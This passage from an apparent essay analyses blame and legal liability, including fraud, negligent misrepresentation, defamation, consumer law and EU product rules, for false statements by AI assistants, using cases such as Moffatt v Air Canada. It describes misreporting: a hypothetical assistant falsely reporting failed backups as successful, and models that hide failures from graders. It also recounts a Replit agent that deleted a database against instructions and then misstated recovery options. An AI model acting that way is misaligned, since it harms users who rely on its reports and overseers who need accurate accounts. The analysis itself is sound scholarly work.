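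They describe a fight between Anna and Dora to show that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. One attacked the other, who defended herself, and nobody will ever know who the attacker was. Anna's parents should still hope that it wasn't Anna. This seems right, though it may be easier to believe of a violent attack than of a mistaken decision about aid.

One objection is that the machine also deprives officials of the chance to do right. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more. Suppose a correct decision about a job application is worth +10 and a wrong one −10. Someone who gets two applications right scores 20, and so does someone who gets three right but rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice (3 × 10 − 10). Yet it seems better to be the first person.

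This argument applies to deception more easily than Danaher's does. If human assistants sometimes lied about backups and an AI assistant gave false reports equally often, using the AI would mean fewer liars. But this would benefit only the people who would otherwise have lied, and the bookkeeper would be just as badly informed. There would also be no benefit if someone introduced the AI so that no employee had to lie in person, because whoever introduced it would be a deceiver too.

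### Doing without blame

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, questions whether blame is worth protecting. She identifies two main aims of holding people responsible: to encourage responsible behaviour and to get people to repair the harm they do. Blame can hinder both. It may teach people to avoid censure rather than harm, and she cites research suggesting that blame makes it harder for people with addictions to change.

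One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. According to Waller, the company used to fire assembly-line workers for their mistakes, so workers hid them, and small problems grew into large ones. Toyota later began to treat workers who reported problems as valuable contributors, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. These cases don't prove that removing blame made the difference, since the organisations may have changed other things too. But it could have helped, because workers have a reason to hide mistakes if managers punish only the ones they discover. Similarly, a model can learn to hide failures if its graders penalise only the false reports they catch.

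Gogoshin's argument is particularly plausible for deception, because false reports are hard to find. A tester who discovers that the assistant hides failures is more likely to speak up if nobody will fire her colleagues for it. But a company that relies on testers' reports can't be as forgiving of a manager who deletes them. Even if people shouldn't be blamed for honest mistakes, it seems worth continuing to blame them for deliberate concealment.

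Following Waller, Gogoshin also denies that people can take moral responsibility for things beyond their control, though they can take charge of them, as a captain takes charge of a ship. Kiener doesn't think anyone can volunteer for blame either, so the two disagree less than this suggests. He distinguishes losing the ability to blame someone from losing the conversation in which people explain themselves to one another. For the bookkeeper, losing that conversation would be worse. If a careful deployer tells her what went wrong, helps her recover her files and warns the florist, she would gain little from having someone to resent.

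## Legal liability without an intention to deceive

An explanation would not cover the cost of rebuilding a client's accounts, so the bookkeeper might sue. Fraud is the legal claim closest to her grievance, but it is one of the hardest to win.

### Why fraud rarely fits

In English law and the systems descended from it, a claimant suing for fraud has to show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and meant the claimant to rely on it. The claimant also has to show that she relied on it and lost something as a result.

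The classic case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's prospectus told investors that it had the right to run its trams by steam. But it needed the Board of Trade's consent. The directors assumed they would get it, and the Board refused. An investor sued the directors for fraud and lost, because they had honestly believed what they wrote. The House of Lords held that a false statement made in honest belief isn't fraud, even if the belief was careless.

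The bookkeeper will struggle to find anyone with the required state of mind. The assistant isn't a legal person, so she can't sue it, and philosophers dispute whether it believes anything. She can sue the company that deployed it, but courts normally judge what a company knew by what its people knew, and nobody there had heard of her backup.

To assess a machine's actions, courts have occasionally examined what a human knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. That approach is reasonable for a program that follows its author's rules, but when an AI system states that "the backup is complete", no programmer wrote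 that sentence. The trial judge had suggested that the law might have to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

Fraud remains possible if somebody did know. Suppose testers told a manager that the assistant reported failed backups as successful, and he released it unchanged. A lawyer could argue that the company was reckless about the truth of all such reports, but she would need the company's records to prove it.

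### Rules that don't require knowledge

Other rules let a victim or a regulator act without proving that anyone knew the statement was false.

| Rule | Who pays | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Does losing imply fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (Canada) | The company that made the statement | A duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance and loss | Yes, carelessness |
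| Defamation (Georgia, US) | The publisher | A damaging false statement of fact and negligence; for public figures, knowledge or recklessness | Yes |
| Injunction against a false statement (Germany) | The speaker has to stop, and may owe legal costs | A false statement that is the speaker's own and violates the claimant's rights | No |
| Misleading commercial practices (EU) | The trader | Misleading information likely to change an average consumer's decision as a customer | No |
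| Deceptive practices (US) | The company, under an official order | A material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers | No |
| Banned AI techniques (EU) | The provider or deployer, as a fine | A manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts decisions and does, or is likely to do, significant harm | Nobody need have intended the harm |
| Product liability (EU) | The manufacturer | A defect, damage and a causal link | No |

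### A chatbot's advice about a fare

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that passengers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

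In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, that the advice was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the advice and lost money as a result. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal set damages at the difference, C$650.88.

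Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Many accounts present his description as the airline's own claim. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The argument would have been nearly as remarkable if it had been about a human employee, since companies are usually liable for what their staff tell customers.

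The decision contains very little evidence that Air Canada was careless. The airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers inferred a lack of care mainly because it did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. This comes close to making the airline pay simply because its chatbot was wrong. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might have won. In a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially.

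### False statements about other people

Defamation law gives a claim to the person a statement is about, not to the person who believed it. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge dismissed the case in May 2025.

The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* gave three reasons for dismissing the defamation suit. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), she found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. The ABA Journal reports that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. She also found that OpenAI had not been negligent or acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is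 false or being reckless about whether it is. Finally, Walters admitted that the output hadn't harmed him, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge as saying that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". If foreseeing mistakes were enough for negligence, no amount of care would protect a company that ran a language model. This seems right as an account of negligence, since a road builder who can estimate the deaths on his road isn't careless for that reason alone. The principle doesn't protect a company that knew of a particular fault and ignored a cheap remedy.

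Her point about reasonable readers is more troubling if other courts extend it. Companies advertise these systems as useful sources of information. If a general warning means that no reasonable person believes the output, a company could invite people to rely on its assistant and then call them unreasonable for doing so.

The Regional Court of Munich rejected a similar argument in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results, had linked two publishing companies to scams. One summary began by stating that the company was "known for dubious business practices". The AI had confused the publishers with other firms. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that none of the linked sources made the connection. The court issued a temporary injunction against Google and held that the summaries were Google's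 own statements, which is close to the view of philosophers who defend proxy assertion.

Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*, the judges found that nothing in the summary indicated it was unreliable. The ruling isn't final, and Google has said it will appeal.

The two courts were deciding different legal questions. Walters had to prove fault to win damages, whereas German law lets a court stop a false statement without finding anyone at fault. But the courts also seem to disagree about how much a general warning changes the meaning of a confident sentence. The Munich court's view is more convincing. In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, Boyd (2026) imagines a friend who confidently gives him wrong directions to a restaurant and then adds that he is only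 human. The friend still owes him an apology despite that disclaimer.

Victims may also find it hard to prove how far a false statement spread. Simon Newcomb, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Court holds Google liable for inaccurate AI Overviews*, points out that an AI may answer the same question differently each time, so one screenshot doesn't show what other people saw.

### Misleading customers

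A company can break EU consumer law by making an innocent mistake. A Hungarian customer of the cable company UPC wanted to cancel his contract at the end of the period he had paid for, and asked the company when that was. It gave him the wrong date, so he paid two providers for the same few days. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that giving him the wrong date was a misleading commercial practice. It didn't matter that UPC had misinformed only one customer, that it hadn't meant to, or that he could have found the right date himself.

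The same reasoning would apply if an AI assistant had given him the date. But the rules protect only consumers, so they wouldn't help a bookkeeper who uses the software for work. They also concern decisions people make as customers, such as whether to buy, pay or cancel, so they apply less clearly to a false report that leads someone to wipe a laptop than to one that leads someone to renew a subscription.

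In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim or omission was material and likely to mislead reasonable customers. It doesn't have to prove that anybody was actually misled (Free Press, 2026) or that anybody intended to deceive. The florist's report could therefore count against a company even though she never discovered it was false.

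Until recently, the FTC applied this rule mostly to companies' claims about their AI products, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "robot lawyer". On 1 July 2026, it proposed a policy statement about the products' outputs. Its central claim is that companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC (2026) is particularly concerned about undisclosed ideological aims, and argues that Colorado's AI law pushes companies towards them.

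Under the FTC's proposal, false outputs caused by technological limitations don't raise concerns under Section 5 by themselves, but misrepresenting how often they occur may, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that companies can reduce their risk by disclosing their systems' objectives, provided they don't hide the disclosure in their terms of service.

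Section 5 doesn't require intention, but the proposal reintroduces that requirement at the design stage. If the assistant misread the log once, the proposal wouldn't cover the false report. If training rewarded reports of success, it is less clear whether the proposal applies. The designer wanted satisfied customers, and an investigator could call that an undisclosed objective that competed with accuracy. But the designer may have thought that the two went together.

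PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* objects that the agency has no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. Schmutz, in *Pay no attention to the AI behind the curtain*, goes further and argues that language models never aim at accuracy, so their errors aren't failed attempts at it. That is too strong, because designers do train models to be accurate. But designers also train them to please people, and false reports that result from this are hard to classify as either deliberate distortions or honest mistakes.

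Public comments closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal at the start of September. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law. The bookkeeper couldn't sue under Section 5 herself, because only the FTC can enforce it.

### Deceptive techniques under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The decision must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

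Because the ban covers effects, a regulator needn't prove that anyone aimed to distort people's decisions. Under the Act's preamble, the company needn't have intended the harm either. But the word "purposefully" suggests that intent matters, and lawyers can argue over whether it applies to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones.

Misreading a single log hardly counts as a technique. A trained habit of reporting success regardless of what happened is more likely to count, especially if the company knew about it and kept it. The regulator would still have to show that losing business records is significant harm. Any fine would go to the state, so the bookkeeper would need a separate claim to recover her loss.

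### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes even manufacturers who took every care pay for damage from defects. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove.

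The directive also addresses the defence that Matthias gave his elevator manufacturer, that the machine had changed itself since installation. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that is much narrower than a defence that they themselves didn't foresee it.

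It is uncertain when a false statement counts as a defect. In 2021, under the older directive, the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The court held that the advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information isn't a product.

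The backup report is arguably more like a fuel gauge reading than a newspaper column, because showing whether the copying worked is part of the software's purpose. A general-purpose chatbot's medical advice would be harder to classify.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. This would have helped victims who could show that a company had been careless but couldn't trace a particular sentence to the careless act. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, a decision that Medsker and Virmani (2026) regret in *The accountability vacuum*. People whose losses fall outside the product rules therefore have to rely on national law.

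### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

Medsker and Virmani describe a real case that resembles the backup case in reverse. In 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a coding company, deleted a user's database despite an instruction not to touch it. When the user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could recover the data, the agent falsely told him that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself. Medsker and Virmani say that the agent lied, though the incident alone doesn't show whether it meant to mislead him. Their stronger point is that saying an agent acted "autonomously" sounds like an explanation but draws attention away from the people who decided what the agent was allowed to do.

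California has written a version of this point into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore couldn't use the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the victim was partly to blame. The law also creates no new right to sue, so the bookkeeper would need some other claim, such as negligence. Matthias argued that the manufacturer couldn't predict or prevent what the machine did. A company in California can still make that argument, because it doesn't rely on blaming the machine, which the law rules out.

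### A duty to limit careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that existing rules do not cover much of the damage done by "careless speech", meaning answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about obvious inventions than about small inaccuracies and oversimplifications that even experts may not notice. Each does little harm by itself, but together they may erode shared knowledge.

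The idea comes partly from Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which he defines as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter cares only about the effect of his words. This helps with the law's difficulty in applying fraud, because a provider could be answerable for careless speech even if no one knew the truth.

Wachter and colleagues looked for duties to tell the truth in EU law and found few. Those that exist mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions. So they propose a new duty for companies that provide language models, whether for general or narrow uses. Providers would have to:

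- bring their models closer to the truth, through processes that are open and democratic;
- design them to draw on a plurality of representative sources;
- reduce careless speech, though not eliminate it.

The duty wouldn't depend on an individual victim's loss, so it would cover the florist's report as well as the bookkeeper's. It would also require providers to do more than warn users. Wachter and colleagues found that Google's help page for Gemini advised users to double-check answers with a button, then warned that the button could make mistakes too.

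The main difficulty is deciding what counts as true. On disputed questions, a legal duty of truthfulness could give regulators the influence over AI output that Tarsney wants to avoid. Requiring multiple sources may help, but it can also give weight to people who are wrong. Neither problem arises when an assistant reports on a backup, because the report can be checked against the log. The duty would therefore be easiest to enforce against plain falsehoods, although its proponents are more concerned about subtle ones.

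They found their best precedent in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice had held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. That liability was limited because Google didn't have to check suggestions in advance. The Munich ruling, if it survives the appeal, goes further by treating the AI's sentences as Google's own.

### The backup case under two rules

Suppose the bookkeeper sues the deployer for negligent misrepresentation in a court that follows the tribunal's approach in *Moffatt*. She was a paying customer, so the deployer probably owed her a duty of care. The report was false, she relied on it when she wiped the laptop, and she lost her files. The deployer will say she should have read the log, but she can reply that the assistant's job was to make that unnecessary.

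The result then depends on whether the deployer was careless. The customer should win if the deployer never tested the assistant on failed backups, but she will probably lose if it tested thoroughly and built in a check that an overnight update happened to defeat. Unlike Air Canada, the deployer will probably produce its contract, and if she is a business customer, she may have agreed to a limit on what she can claim.

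Now suppose she lives in the EU, bought the software after the new product rules took effect, and sues under them. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the deployer's precautions are no defense. The overnight update probably isn't a defense either, because engineers could have used existing knowledge to discover that the check would miss an unfamiliar error message. She has a good argument that the software was defective.

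The bookkeeper still loses, because the directive covers lost data only if it isn't used for professional purposes, and her clients' accounts plainly are. A parent who wiped a laptop full of family photographs after the same false report could bring a claim under the directive even if the deployer had been careful. The bookkeeper can recover only by proving fault. The florist can't recover under either rule because she lost nothing.

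### Payment without an accusation

Liability can still change what companies do. In the earlier example, false reports led 100 people a day to delete their only copy of something. Suppose each loses $500, and an automatic check costing $10,000 a day would prevent 90% of these losses. If everyone claims, the check saves the company $45,000 a day in compensation, so the company has a strong reason to build it. If only one in ten claims, the check saves $4,500 a day, which is less than it costs.

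Few people seek compensation for small losses. Moffatt spent months corresponding with the airline, and then more time on a legal case, to recover C$650.88. A company that pays only those who complain also saves money when its falsehoods are hard to detect. A regulator is better placed than the courts to correct this if it can test assistants without waiting for a victim.

Compensation also wouldn't establish that anyone meant to deceive the bookkeeper. A manufacturer that pays for a defect hasn't admitted to carelessness or deceit. The tribunal in *Moffatt* found that Air Canada had been careless, but did not find that it had tried to mislead anyone. Even a ruling that a company engaged in a "deceptive practice" under Section 5 means only that its conduct was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. In that respect American consumer law already uses something like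 behavioural deception, and it applied this standard to human sellers long before chatbots existed.

Suing may still help the bookkeeper find out what happened, because courts can make companies hand over test results and internal messages. If these show that a manager knew about the false reports and let them continue because customers liked good news, the bookkeeper may be able to prove fraud after all.
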